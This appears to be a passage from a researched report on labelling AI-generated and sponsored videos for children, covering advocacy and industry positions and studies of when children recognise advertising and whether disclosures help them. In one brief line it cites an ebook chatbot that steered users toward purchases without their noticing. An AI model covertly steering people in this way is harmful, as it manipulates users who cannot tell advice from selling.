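- ban AI-generated "Made for Kids" videos from the main site
- stop recommending AI-generated content to anyone under 18
- give parents a switch that blocks AI content even when a child searches for it
- stop investing in AI-generated videos for children.

The last item refers to Google's $1 million investment in Animaj, a studio that makes AI videos for children, including babies. YouTube told Fortune (2026) that it was developing AI labels for YouTube Kids. This is progress on the first request, but meeting the second would make the labels unnecessary because YouTube Kids would have no AI videos.

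Whether a video was made with AI is only a rough guide to whether it is good for children. Lowenstein, on the same panel as Franz, said what mattered was whether people had designed a programme around child development, and he hoped AI could help make good programmes available in dozens of languages. A ban on AI videos would block some of those programmes but still allow videos of real children unwrapping sponsored toys.

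The letter also relies on "the absence of evidence that AI slop is safe for children", which makes Google responsible for proving safety. That seems reasonable for videos aimed at babies, but a lot of human-made children's video would fail the same test.

Finally, bans are hard to enforce. The platform removed some of the most notorious slop channels in early 2026, but Tubefilter reports that new ones appear faster than YouTube can deal with them. This is partly why Fairplay concentrates on recommendations, which YouTube controls directly. But YouTube would still need to know which videos AI had made.

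### Labelling only what deceives

The advertising industry argued that California's law on synthetic performers "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", MediaPost reported. Four advertising associations opposed the bill outright. A coalition led by TechNet, a network of technology executives, opposed it unless lawmakers made changes. The coalition included the state's Chamber of Commerce and the Motion Picture Association. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026) objected to "a broad labeling mandate on advertisements that deceive no one".

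Misleading advertising is already illegal, and they argue that a synthetic performer does not by itself mislead anyone about a product. TechNet's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), a June letter to lawmakers, gives the example of an AI-generated hand that accurately models the product. Someone choosing a watch learns as much from a synthetic wrist as from a real one. The coalition wanted a label only where an advert would otherwise be "likely to deceive a reasonable consumer regarding a material claim". A material claim is one that could affect the decision to buy.

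Industry groups have objected to the costs and scope of mandatory labelling. In *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition Over Broad Scope*, Anderson, speaking for the American Association of Advertising Agencies, warned that agencies would have to make separate New York versions of national campaigns, and that the bill could cover established techniques like computer animation and autotune. TechNet worried about lawsuits over whether a notice was clear enough.

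TechNet also warned of "label fatigue", the Commission's worry that people tune out frequent notices. This may be the industry's best point about children, though TechNet's letters never mention them. A child who sees "AI" on every lullaby has little reason to pay attention when the same label appears on a toy advert.

The legal objections look weaker. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that American courts generally let governments require advertisers to include plain facts that prevent confusion, and it thought the state probably had a substantial interest in doing so here. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected public prosecutors to bring nearly all the cases, because private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money.

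TechNet proposed testing whether an advert would mislead a reasonable consumer about a purchase. This test suits children poorly because toy adverts often persuade someone other than the purchaser. The six-year-old wants the toy, but the parent pays for it and may never see the advert. The boy's gasp also isn't a factual claim about the toy that anyone could check. TechNet does count fake endorsements among the deceptions it wants to prevent, so it might accept a label on this video. But an advertiser could argue that the boy was only there to set a mood, and TechNet asked for an exemption for "illustrative or thematic" performers who endorse nothing.

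TechNet also wanted to exempt audio-only adverts, partly because a spoken notice uses up scarce airtime. But spoken notices are the most likely to reach children who can't read.

### Where the positions are compatible

These views conflict less than they seem to. Rosenthal and Virkkunen are talking about what people have a right to, and Franz about what works. A parent can have a right to know that AI made a video even if knowing this doesn't help the toddler. Fairplay's own list of requests begins with clear labels.

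Helberger and colleagues want people to be able to filter out AI content. Radesky proposes nearly the same thing, a "no AI-generated content" switch together with watermarks. Such a switch would work much better if videos carried machine-readable marks, which the EU already requires for transparency. These invisible marks may therefore do more for children than the visible label, if platforms use them.

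Although it is wary of regulation, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, called California's Senate Bill 1050 "a useful step" because the bill built on existing advertising law (*California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach*, 2026).

The main positions diverge over cartoons, such as an AI-generated advert with talking mice. Fairplay would label the advert and keep it off YouTube Kids. The advertising industry would do neither, on the grounds that nobody would think the mice were real. Supporters of a right to know could support or oppose a label, depending on whether they think the right covers everything AI makes or only what might pass for real. Helberger and colleagues would say it depends on what the label is meant to achieve.

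The disagreement is also political. Fairplay can welcome labels as a first step, but if lawmakers and companies treat them as a substitute for changing recommendations, even a label that does no direct harm has a drawback.

### The factual questions

Much of the remaining disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer.

- When do children recognise persuasion? If most six-year-olds already understand what adverts are for, a label need only remind them. If that understanding comes at 10 or 12, a label for younger children appeals to knowledge they don't have, and Fairplay's case covers most of primary school.
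- Do disclosures help children recognise persuasion sooner? The case for better design needs at least some notices to do this, for children of a known age, outside a laboratory as well as in one.
- Does recognising persuasion protect a child? Some children may know exactly what an advert is and want the toy just as much. Clearer notices would then improve their understanding without reducing the pressure on them, and lessons about advertising would have to teach more than recognition.
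- Does knowing that AI made something change its influence? An AI label could fail here even with an attentive adult. That would weaken the Commission's hope of reducing manipulation, but not Rosenthal's claim that consumers have a right to know.
- Who acts after the label appears? It could be the child, a parent, a teacher or the platform. Franz's objection is strongest if the answer is usually nobody, and much weaker if platforms use the same information to decide what to recommend.

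## At what age children recognise advertising and its purpose

Arguments about when children understand advertising often cite one of two ages. Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004) put it at 7 or 8 in the American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*, and thought the evidence strong enough to recommend restricting adverts aimed at younger children. The other age, 12, comes from Bjurström, whose 1994 research helped persuade the Swedish government to ban television advertising to under-12s, according to the Advertising Association's industry review, *Children and commercial communications* (2014).

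The two ages conflict less than they seem to. Recognising an advert, knowing that it is meant to sell something, and knowing that it is meant to change what you want are separate abilities that children acquire years apart. Bjurström was also describing when *most* children have a fuller understanding of advertising, and he accepted that some develop it sooner.

### Telling an advert from a programme

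Children learn to spot television adverts early. In 1981 Stutts, Vance and Hudleson showed children a cartoon interrupted by an advert and asked them to keep a hand on a red square for as long as they thought the advert was on. Five- and seven-year-olds could do this, but three-year-olds couldn't. A year later Levin and two colleagues asked children to speak up whenever an advert appeared in a tape of clips. Even three-year-olds did better than chance, and five-year-olds were right 80% of the time.

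Ali (2008) reviewed these experiments in *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet* before running new ones in Britain and Indonesia, and concluded that children usually recognise nearly all television adverts by the age of five. Wilcox and colleagues largely agree, but think recognition is patchy below the age of four or five. Younger children often describe an advert as if it were a scene in the programme.

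Five-year-olds who can tell adverts from programmes still know very little about adverts. They typically tell the two apart because adverts are shorter or funnier. When Bijmolt, Claassen and Brus tested children aged 5 to 8 in 1998, 90% could distinguish adverts from programmes, but only 8% of the five- and six-year-olds could describe the difference.

Children take longer to recognise advertising as well as adults do. *Comparing children's and adults' cognitive advertising competences in the Netherlands* (Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg, 2010) surveyed 294 children aged 8 to 12 and 198 adults aged 18 to 30. Most children reached the adult level of recognition at around 9 or 10. Matching adults is a stricter standard than doing better than chance, which probably explains much of the gap between 5 and 9.

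### Knowing what the advert is for

Children understand an advert's purpose later, at an age that depends on how much a researcher expects them to understand. In one of the first studies, Robertson and Rossiter (1974) required a child to tell adverts from programmes, know that somebody was behind them, know whom they were for, understand that they were symbolic, and be able to criticise what they showed. Wilcox and colleagues concentrate on persuasive intent, which they say a child understands only on seeing that advertisers gain from persuading people, and so present the product in the best light and may exaggerate. A six-year-old who says "they want you to buy it" understands selling intent but is still some way short of understanding persuasive intent in this sense.

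Most of the evidence comes from interviews. Ward, Wackman and Wartella (1977) asked children between about 5 and 11 what a television advert was. Only a few of the youngest gave answers showing they knew adverts try to persuade, compared with a quarter of the eight-year-olds and fewer than half of the eleven-year-olds.

Oates, Blades and Gunter got similar results 25 years later. They showed children aged 6, 8 and 10 a cartoon with unfamiliar adverts for sweets, bubble gum and a fruit drink, and asked them the next day what the adverts were for. Only a quarter of the eight-year-olds and a third of the ten-year-olds understood that the adverts were meant to persuade them. Chan and McNeal gave a questionnaire to 1,800 Chinese children aged 7 to 12. Only those over 8 got more than half of the answers right, even though they could sometimes guess which box to tick.

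Young children have trouble understanding the purpose of other kinds of television as well as adverts. In *Age Differences in Children's Perceptions of Message Intent*, Blosser and Roberts (1985) showed 90 children aged 4 to 11 television news, adverts, educational clips and public service announcements. Even the youngest followed what happened in them and could identify the types that have everyday names, but few children under 8 could correctly explain what any of them was for. A label might therefore teach a preschooler to call a clip "AI", or even "an advert", without helping the child understand why somebody made it.

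The usual explanation for young children's difficulty with adverts is that understanding one means taking the point of view of somebody you can't see, who wants something different from you. In 1973 Ward and Wackman grouped children aged 5 to 12 by their level of thinking, which they measured separately from age. About half of the five- and six-year-olds were at the lowest level, as were 41% of the seven- and eight-year-olds, and children at that level were likely to understand adverts poorly. Wilcox and colleagues describe other studies that are consistent with this explanation. In a role-playing experiment with Sesame Street characters, preschoolers understood buying well before they understood selling. Six-year-olds who wanted a place on a team failed to describe themselves favourably.

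Small children know something about persuasion, because they often attempt it themselves. Chan and McNeal found that some Chinese four- and five-year-olds, when their parents refused to buy them something, started negotiating with their godparents. But children under 8 seem to have little skill at persuasion and to be unable to notice when a stranger is trying to persuade them.

Watching more adverts doesn't seem to help children recognise persuasive intent. Wilcox and colleagues report that heavy television viewers were no better at it than other children of the same age, and conclude that the understanding depends on mental development, not experience. That is a reason to doubt the common idea that today's children understand advertising because they have grown up surrounded by it. Wilcox and colleagues also note that many children with developmental disabilities find it harder than others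 to see someone else's perspective, so an age limit based on averages will often be too low for them.

Children's scepticism about advertising seems to grow partly out of disappointment with products. In 2003, Oates, Blades, Gunter and Don ran discussion groups with children aged 6 to 10. The youngest tended to believe adverts. The eight-year-olds were becoming critical, especially after a bad experience with a product, and by 10 the children were less inclined to believe adverts in general.

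In the Dutch survey, 12-year-olds still understood advertising's selling and persuasive intent less well than adults did, although nine- and ten-year-olds already recognised advertising as well as adults. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg also confirmed that children understand selling intent before persuasive intent. The adults surveyed were all 30 or under, so the survey provides no evidence of whether an 80-year-old would do as well.

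### John's stages

Many researchers fit these findings into a scheme by the marketing scholar Deborah Roedder John. John (1999), in *Consumer Socialization of Children*, reviewed 25 years of work on how children learn to be consumers, and proposed that they pass through a series of stages:

- In the perceptual stage, from about 3 to 7, children go by what they can see and hear. They know an advert by its length or its jingle.
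- In the analytical stage, from about 7 to 11, they learn to recognise what an advertiser is trying to do.
- In the reflective stage, from about 11 to 16, they learn about advertisers' tactics and get better at everything they learned before.

The scheme is consistent with a theory she published in 1981 about how children use what they have learned. As Ali explains it, children under 7 have trouble storing and retrieving information. From 7 to 11 they can retrieve and use what they know, but usually only when prompted. From about 12 they can do it unprompted.

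If the theory is right, notices can help most between the ages of about 7 and 11, since younger children know too little about advertising for a notice to remind them of it, and older ones should manage more often without one. A nine-year-old may be able to explain what adverts are for and still not think about it while watching a toy being unboxed, and a notice could prompt them to. The notice would have to mention advertising, which an "AI" label does not do.

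The stages are a useful summary but less precise than they look. The ages are averages, and Ward and Wackman's results suggest that two seven-year-olds can be at quite different points. Also, most of the research on how children understand adverts was about television. Researchers have since studied much more than age. *Fifty years of consumer socialization research*, a review of 1,162 articles, groups the field by who and what children learn from: family, peers and influencers, technology, and culture.

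### Interviews, pictures and dolls' houses

Interviews can underestimate what small children understand, because they know more than they can put into words. Bijmolt's five-year-olds, for example, could spot adverts but couldn't describe them. To avoid this problem, Donohue, Henke and Donohue used a test in 1980 that children could answer without talking. They showed children aged 2 to 6 a cereal advert and asked them to show what the character in it wanted them to do by pointing to one of two pictures, a shopping trip or a child watching television. About three-quarters of the children under 6 and nearly all the six-year-olds pointed to the shopping trip.

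If that result is sound, the age of 8 is wrong by several years. Researchers have since repeated and revised the test, with very mixed results. The table gives some of these results as Ali reports them. "Right" means that the child chose the shop or its equivalent, or showed in words an awareness of persuasive intent.

| Test | Age | Right | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donohue and colleagues (1980): two pictures | 6 | nearly all | 50% |
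| Macklin (1985): four pictures | 3–5 | 12% | 25% |
| Ballard-Campbell (1983): three photographs, all showing the toy | 6 | a third | 33% |
| Ballard-Campbell: the same children, in words | 6 | a fifth | – |
| Owen and colleagues (2007): four cartoons, more than one choice allowed | 7 | 60% | about 50% |
| Owen and colleagues: the same children, in words | 7 | 19% | – |
| Ali: five model rooms, food adverts, British children | 6 | 15–25% | 20% |
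| Ali: five model rooms, toy advert, British children | 6 | 53% | 20% |

The original test had serious flaws. Only the shopping picture contained the cereal packet, so a child could answer correctly by matching the packets. Children may also have preferred the picture of a supermarket to one of a child watching television, and no separate group was asked which picture they liked. Macklin got a similar result to Donohue with two pictures, but when she offered four, the preschoolers did worse than chance. When Ballard-Campbell put the toy in every photograph, six-year-olds did no better than chance, while four-fifths of eight-year-olds were right.

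Ali's version of the pointing test used dolls' house models of a shop, a kitchen, a dining room, a sitting room and a garden, each containing the product. Children watched an advert and chose where it was meant to send the doll. With food adverts, British children up to the age of 7 chose the shop no more often than they would have by guessing. Nearly 90% of adults chose it. Ali also asked the children what adverts are for, and those who could explain were no more likely to choose the shop. Ali concluded that the pointing tests hadn't revealed any understanding that children couldn't put into words, and that the estimate of 7 or 8 for understanding advertising's purpose should stand.

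That seems mostly right, but the model rooms also have problems. Only 44% of the eight-year-olds chose the shop, although most of the children of about that age could explain persuasive intent when asked, so the task makes some children look less able than they are. Zarouali and colleagues report a related criticism of picture tests, that an advertiser may want children to do several of the things pictured, but the researcher counts only one as correct.

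The toy advert gave Ali an awkward result, and it is the most relevant one for videos of toys. Ali showed 15 five-year-olds and 15 six-year-olds an American advert for a light-up yo-yo, and the children chose where a doll would go. Eight of the six-year-olds chose the shop, and seven of them said the doll would go there to buy the yo-yo. Six of the five-year-olds chose the shop, and three gave buying as the reason. A third of the children sent the doll to the sitting room, mostly to sit down or watch television.

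The groups were small, and the difference from the food adverts could be chance. Still, perhaps half of six-year-olds understand that a toy advert is meant to get people to buy the toy. When Ali asked who makes adverts, though, only two of the six-year-olds and none of the five-year-olds gave a sensible answer. Even the children who understood that adverts are meant to sell things had no clear idea that a company was behind them.

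Martin's 1997 meta-analysis pooled 23 studies and found a correlation of 0.37 between children's age and their understanding of advertising's purpose, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that age is associated with about 14% of the variation in children's understanding. The rest includes differences between children of the same age and chance. Results also varied with the method used, including whether children answered in words and whether researchers asked about information or persuasion.

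Wilcox and colleagues object that Martin pooled studies of selling intent with studies of persuasive intent, which is harder to understand, and that this would blur any relationship with age. The objection is fair, and it also supports the point that findings depend on method. Hardly anyone disputes that older children understand more, but people disagree about which age to write into a rule, and the questions researchers ask can move that age by a few years. Ali notes that marketers have cited the pointing tests to justify advertising to younger children.

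Interviews probably slightly overestimate the age at which children understand selling intent. There is no good evidence that children understand persuasive intent before 7 or 8, and quite a lot of evidence that many still don't at 10.

### Adverts without a clear edge

Nearly all of these tests used adverts with a beginning and an end, but the whole toy video is both entertainment and advert, so no boundary separates the two.

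Dale Kunkel, who later co-wrote the task force's report, tested a mild version of this in *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials*, a 1988 study of adverts that use the characters of the programme around them. Children saw adverts for a Flintstones cereal and a Smurfs cereal during either a Flintstones or a Smurfs cartoon. Both the four- and five-year-olds and the seven- and eight-year-olds were less likely to recognise an advert when its characters matched the cartoon's, even though eight-year-olds can usually spot a television advert easily.

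In *Developmental differences in children's reactions to a toy advertisement* (1992), Wilson and Weiss found a similar effect, but only in younger children. They showed girls aged 4 to 11 a toy advert along with either a cartoon based on the toy or an unrelated one. Girls aged 4 to 6 were worse at recognising the advert and understanding its purpose when the cartoon was about the same toy, even if the two weren't next to each other. Girls of 7 and over weren't affected.

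Children recognise adverts less easily on web pages than on television. Ali made versions of real children's web pages with and without adverts, and asked children aged 6, 8 and 10 to point to any adverts on printed copies. Across this and two follow-up experiments in Britain and Indonesia, fewer than a third of the six-year-olds could identify the adverts, although nearly all children of that age can do so on television. Ali's explanation is that a television advert has the screen to itself for half a minute, and in Britain a short announcement usually separates it from the programme, while a web advert shares the page with other content. Printing the pages also removed any movement that might have made the adverts easier to spot.

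Vanwesenbeeck and colleagues found that Belgian children missed more than twice as many web banners as television commercials. The children also mistook ordinary content for advertising, on average in 1.67 of six television clips and 2.78 of six web pages. Counting both kinds of mistake, the average child misjudged about 21% of the television clips and 43% of the web pages, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

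Older children were no better than younger ones at spotting banners, but they were clearly better at not reporting adverts on ordinary pages. Learning to recognise advertising on the web may therefore largely mean learning what isn't advertising. The youngest children may have pressed "yes" too readily, which would have made them look better at finding adverts than they were.

Older children may still miss the commercial purpose of a whole website. In 1999 Henke showed children aged 9 to 11 five sites, including those of Toys R Us and Ben & Jerry's. Only about a tenth thought the sites were there to advertise, and the rest thought they were there to entertain. However, Henke and Fontenot report in *Children And Internet Use* that American fourth-graders (aged 9 or 10) could identify the persuasive purpose of commercial sites and tell them apart from charity and government ones. The results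 may differ because comparing sites is easier than explaining what one of them is for.

Games can hide an advert's purpose completely. Wilcox and colleagues describe one on the Barbie website that asked a girl which clothes and activities she liked, then suggested the Barbie doll that would make a good friend for her. To see this as advertising, a child has to understand why a company would want to know her hobbies. Product placement, in which a company gets its brand into a film or programme, can also hide its purpose because there is no separate advert to find. When Ali was writing, there had been very little research on whether children notice it.

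*Children and advertising*, a guide from the Canadian media literacy organisation MediaSmarts, summarises a study of children in Portugal (Nascimento, 2022). The study found that children aged 8 to 12 can generally recognise the adverts that play before YouTube videos, which look much like television adverts, but most don't realise that unboxing videos are also likely to be adverts. YouTube Kids doesn't allow sponsored videos, but unboxing videos are very popular there.

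Some of the children understood that YouTubers who show products are probably paid, but still took the praise as genuine. Perhaps they saw no contradiction in someone being paid to recommend a toy they really love, and sometimes there is none. Even so, a child who knows about the payment can still miss the bias, which is what the task force meant by persuasive intent.

Children who can recognise advertising and its techniques often don't notice them without prompting, according to MediaSmarts, which cites Digón-Regueiro and Sánchez-Blanco's 2024 study of children watching "kidfluencers", child stars who promote products online. This fits John's account of the middle years.

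### Adults and unfamiliar formats

Adults can also fail to recognise advertising. Native advertising is paid content made to look like whatever surrounds it. A recent form is Salvi and colleagues' ebook chatbot, whose steering most people failed to notice. Nothing in the conversation marked which parts were advice and which were selling.

The age at which children can recognise a television advert is therefore a poor guide to when they can recognise a sponsored toy video. The Portuguese results suggest that an age limit of 8, taken from the television studies, would leave out many children who can't recognise an unboxing video as an advert. With a format as new as the shopping chatbot, most people may not recognise the advertising unaided at any age.

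## Whether disclosures help children recognise persuasion

A notice might be enough for children of 9 or 10 if they only need reminding of what they already know about adverts. That is the reasoning behind sponsorship notices on influencer videos, and American television tried something similar fifty years ago.

### Separators and disclaimers on television

In 1974 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, told television stations to keep adverts clearly separate from children's programmes. Stations began to insert "separators", clips of about five seconds with a line such as "We'll be right back after these messages". In 1979 Palmer and McDowell tested some of the networks' separators on children in kindergarten and first grade, who are about 5 to 7. Children who saw them were no better at identifying adverts than children who didn't. Wilcox and colleagues,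 reviewing this and later work, concluded that separators generally don't help children recognise adverts.

The likely reason is that the clips looked like more of the programme, since many featured characters from the cartoon they interrupted. The line was also little use to a child who didn't know that "messages" meant adverts. These results are a good reason to distrust notices that blend in with their surroundings, but they don't show that a more distinct notice would fail.

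Disclaimers are notices about the product itself, such as "batteries not included". In 1977 Liebert and colleagues compared a standard disclaimer with a plainer one. Fewer than one in four children from kindergarten to second grade (about 5 to 8) understood "some assembly required", according to Encyclopedia.com's article on children and advertising. Children who got this wording understood no better than those who got no disclaimer. The wording "you have to put it together" more than doubled the proportion who understood.

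The standard phrase met the industry's obligations but informed hardly any of the children it was for. In 2004 the American Psychological Association's task force was still asking advertisers to use the plain version, according to ScienceBlog's *TV ads lead to unhealthy habits in young*.

Plain words could easily help here because a five-year-old knows what putting a toy together involves. The same child may not know why a company would pay somebody to look pleased, and simplifying the wording can't supply that knowledge.

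### Two vlogs and almost the same notice

Researchers who test notices on online videos usually start from a theory of memory close to the one behind John's stages. In this theory, which Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020) explain in *Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children’s Advertising Literacy*, people store what they know about a subject together, so anything connected with the subject can bring the rest to mind. A notice is meant to act as this kind of cue.

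The most encouraging test is Boerman and van Reijmersdal's experiment with the fish-stick vlog. About half of the 112 children first saw the notice that the brand was paying the YouTuber. All then answered questions such as whether the video contained advertising for the fish sticks, on a scale from 1 ("No, certainly not") to 6 ("Yes, certainly"). Children who had seen no notice averaged 3.55, close to the midpoint of 3.5. Those who had seen it and could say what it was about averaged 5.13. They also scored higher on recognising selling intent (3.92 against 2.66) and persuasive intent (4.46 against 3.31).

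These are big differences, but the comparison may overstate the notice's effect. The researchers chose at random which children saw the notice, but they could not control which children remembered it. Children who remembered it may read better or pay closer attention than those who didn't, so they might have understood the video better even without the notice.

It is safer to compare everyone who saw the notice with everyone who didn't. Children who saw it, whether or not they remembered it, had an average recognition score of about 4.6, well above the 3.55 of those who didn't. The gain is a third smaller than when only those who remembered the notice are counted. Boerman and van Reijmersdal report that understanding of selling and persuasive intent also improved in this comparison. Within this age range, older children were no more likely than younger ones to remember the notice.

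Hoek and colleagues tested a disclosure with nearly the same wording and found no effect. In their study, 258 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 7 to 16, watched a video of a YouTuber making pizzas at a well-known chain and offering a school class a free pizza lunch. One group first saw a black screen for ten seconds, with white text stating that the company had paid him to advertise in the video. The other group saw the black screen for the same time without the text.

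Afterwards the children played a sorting game that didn't mention the video, then filled in a questionnaire much like the fish-stick one. In the game, words such as "buy" and "product" came up on a screen, and the children had to assign each one to advertising or news as quickly as they could. If the notice had brought advertising to mind, the children who saw it should have sorted the advertising words faster and with fewer mistakes. They were no faster or more accurate, and the questionnaire showed no effect either. The children's age and prior knowledge of advertising made no difference.

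Of the children shown the notice, 78% reported seeing a text, and 71% of those picked the right wording from a list.

Hoek and colleagues suspect that the children recognised the advertising without a notice because the pizza chain was so prominent. Even the group without a notice averaged 4.65 when asked whether the video contained advertising, more than a point above the equivalent fish-stick group. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the fish-stick children who remembered their notice reached 5.13, which suggests that scores could still have risen.

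If the explanation is right, notices help most where the advertising is well hidden. A notice would then probably help children watching the toy video, because most of the Portuguese children in Nascimento's study didn't realise that unboxing videos were likely to be adverts.

### Stating the purpose

According to the theory behind John's stages, children from about 12 can recall what they know about advertising without a prompt. In *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents' Knowledge*, van Reijmersdal and van Dam (2020) tested disclosures on 406 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16. Their results don't fit the theory very well.

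The pupils watched a popular YouTuber give ten tips for making life easier, three of which involved Fanta. For the first ten seconds, some saw a notice at the top of the screen that he was paid to promote Fanta. Others saw the same notice with "to make you like Fanta" added. The rest saw no notice.

The researchers split the pupils into two age groups, which they describe as 12–14 and 15–16. But the older group's average age was 14.4, so the ranges given in their analysis, 12–13 and 14–16, must be correct.

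The table compares the results with those of the two vlog experiments. All three measured recognition of advertising on the same six-point scale. The "got the message" column shows how many of the children who saw a notice could describe it or pick it out of a list.

| Experiment | Age | What the notice stated | Got the message | Recognition without notice | Recognition with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
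| Boerman and van Reijmersdal | 8–12 | Brand is paying him to advertise | 48% | 3.55 | about 4.6 |
| Hoek and colleagues | 7–16 | Company has paid him to advertise | 55% | 4.65 | 4.88 (no reliable difference) |
| Van Reijmersdal and van Dam | 12–13 | Paid to promote Fanta | 55% (both ages) | 3.55 | 3.65 (no reliable difference) |
| The same | 12–13 | Paid to promote Fanta, to make you like it | 48% (both ages) | 3.55 | 4.08 |
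| The same | 14–16 | Paid to promote Fanta | 55% (both ages) | 3.01 | 4.12 |
| The same | 14–16 | Paid to promote Fanta, to make you like it | 48% (both ages) | 3.01 | 4.16 |

The short notice was enough for the older teenagers. The younger teenagers' scores improved only with the long notice, which spelled out the purpose. Their understanding of persuasive intent followed the same pattern, at 3.18 without a notice, 3.15 with the short one and 3.90 with the long one.

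Without a notice, the older pupils were, oddly, worse at recognising the advertising than the younger ones. Whatever the reason, 14-year-olds don't always think to use what they know about advertising without a prompt. With the right notice, both groups scored about 4.1.

One of the questions on persuasive intent asked whether the video was made to make people like Fanta, which the long notice had just told the pupils. Some may have repeated the notice without thinking any differently about the video. The fish-stick experiment has a milder version of this problem, because the children read that the YouTuber was advertising and then answered a question about whether there was advertising.

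A child who reads and believes the disclosure learns something new, but this result doesn't show that the child would recognise the next sponsored video without being told. Hoek and colleagues' sorting game is a tougher test because children can't answer by repeating the disclosure. Their notice didn't help children in that game.

### When the child likes the person on screen

Many children who watch the same YouTubers week after week come to feel that they know them. Psychologists call this one-sided sense of friendship a parasocial relationship. Boerman and van Reijmersdal measured it by asking children, among other things, whether they wanted to be like the YouTuber and whether they would be sorry if he stopped making videos.

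The notice improved children's understanding that the video was meant to sell fish sticks. How this understanding affected their opinion of the brand depended on how attached they were to the YouTuber. Among children with little attachment, those who remembered the notice and understood the selling intent liked the brand less, by an estimated 1 point on the six-point scale. The drop was about 0.6 points for children with a moderate attachment and a negligible 0.06 for those with a strong one, even though these children also understood that he was selling to them.

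In 2013, Dekker and van Reijmersdal similarly found that a notice on a sponsored episode of *The Oprah Winfrey Show* made viewers more doubtful of the claims about the product, except for those who thought Oprah highly credible.

The fish-stick result needs some caution because it comes from estimates of one pathway in a statistical model, and the average opinion of the brand was practically the same with the notice (4.46) as without it (4.45). The "strongly attached" children scored only 4 out of 6 for attachment. Real fans might be even more forgiving, but the experiment included few of them, as most of the sample hardly ever watched this YouTuber.

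A notice can also weaken a child's bond with a vlogger. Steffi De Jans and two colleagues showed young teenagers a sponsored vlog with the notice "Contains advertising!". The notice helped them recognise the advertising and led them to dislike it more. Those who disliked it trusted the vlogger less and felt less close to the vlogger while watching. Boerman and van Reijmersdal point out that this closeness was felt during one video, whereas a parasocial relationship builds up over many. A single notice may therefore make a child feel less close to an unfamiliar vlogger but have no effect on a child who is already a fan.

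A company could build the same attachment to an AI-generated boy by putting him in every video. A notice would then have the least effect on the children most likely to want what he unwraps, even if they understood it perfectly.

### Symbols, sound and timing

De Pauw, Hudders and Cauberghe (2018) tested warnings on children aged 8 to 10 who watched a film clip containing a brand placement. A visual warning before the clip improved their understanding of the advertising more than one they could only hear. A warning before the clip also worked better than one that appeared at the same time as the product. This fits the idea that a child absorbed in a story has little attention left for anything else.

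The finding about sound is a problem because only a spoken notice can convey words to children who can't read. But the experiment tested children of 8 to 10, most of whom can read, so it doesn't show what would work for a four-year-old.

European broadcasters have to tell viewers when a programme contains product placement, and in Flanders the official symbol is the letters "PP". De Jans and colleagues (2018) designed a different notice for children and showed either that notice or the official symbol to 10- and 11-year-olds. Those who saw the official symbol were worse at recognising the advertising. To understand the letters, a child has to know the term "product placement" already.

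Some studies of notices have found little or no effect. In Van Reijmersdal and Boerman's 2017 study of 13- to 17-year-olds, a notice in a television programme improved their understanding of persuasive intent but not their recognition of the content as advertising. Two studies of notices in advergames (games that companies build around a brand) found no effect on what children understood. Boerman and van Reijmersdal think that playing a game may leave children with no mental capacity to process the notice.

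### Showing the notice three times

European broadcasters must show product placement notices at the start of a programme, after each advert break and at the end. Spielvogel, Naderer and Matthes (2019), in *Again and again*, tested whether repeating the notice has any effect on children. At four Austrian primary schools, 105 children aged 6 to 11 watched a three-minute Alvin and the Chipmunks cartoon that the researchers had edited to include packets of cheeseballs. The broadcaster's notice, a "P" symbol with a short text, stayed on screen for six seconds each time it appeared. Some children saw it three times, some once and some never. A camera recorded where the children looked.

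Repeating the disclosure helped children notice and remember it. They looked at it for 8% of the time it was on screen when it first appeared, 15% the second time and 22% the third. Children who saw it once were only slightly more likely to remember it than children who had never seen it, and that difference could well be due to chance. Those who saw it three times were much more likely to remember it than either group.

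Repeating the notice also changed how children looked at the cheeseballs. During the product's second appearance, children who had already seen the notice twice looked at the packets for 15% of the time available, compared with 24% for those who had seen it once and 22% for those who had not seen it.

But the children didn't understand the advertising any better. Spielvogel and colleagues asked them why the Chipmunks had cheeseballs and who had put them in the film, with three possible answers to each question. About 68% got both wrong, and only 8% got both right. If the children had guessed at random, about 44% would have got both wrong and about 11% both right. Most of them probably weren't guessing. One of the wrong answers was that the Chipmunks like cheeseballs, which is a sensible thing to believe about characters in a story.

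Neither one notice nor three had a direct effect on these answers. If anything, repeating the notice slightly reduced children's understanding of why the product was there, because it led them to look at the product less, and children who looked longer were more likely to understand.

Spielvogel and colleagues interpret this as an unconscious defence, in which the notice leads children to avoid the brand without knowing why. That would be of some use, since a child who doesn't look at the cheeseballs is less exposed to them. But the camera can't show why the children looked away. The second notice and the second batch of cheeseballs both came after the advert break, so the notice may have drawn the children's eyes away from the product.

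### What the pooled results show

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers based on 57 separate sets of data. On average, disclosures improved both recognition of advertising (a correlation of 0.255, where 0 means no effect) and understanding of persuasive intent (0.257).

Of the 50 results on recognition, 40 are from adults and 10 from children or teenagers. The correlation between seeing a notice and recognising the advertising is 0.300 for adults and 0.019 for minors. If half of all viewers, with and without a notice combined, recognised the advertising, a correlation of 0.300 would mean that about 65% of those who saw a notice recognised the advertising, compared with 35% of those who didn't. At 0.019, the figures would be 51% and 49%.

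That is close to a null result for the people who most need the help. It rests on only ten results, though, and "minors" here covers primary school to the late teens. The search for studies ended in December 2019, just before the three experiments in the table appeared, two of which were fairly positive. The effect on minors' understanding of persuasive intent was larger (0.192, against 0.271 for adults), and the gap between the age groups could be due to chance. But only 8 of the 63 results on this measure came from minors.

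The meta-analysis also compares types of notice. These comparisons mix all ages, so they mostly describe adults:

- Notices containing the word "advertising" had about twice the effect on recognition of notices without it (0.418 against 0.204).
- Notices that mentioned the intent to persuade had more than twice the effect on understanding that intent (0.449 against 0.203), although only six results used such a notice.
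- The effect on recognition was nearly twice as large when everyone in the sample was aware of the notice (0.396 against 0.209).
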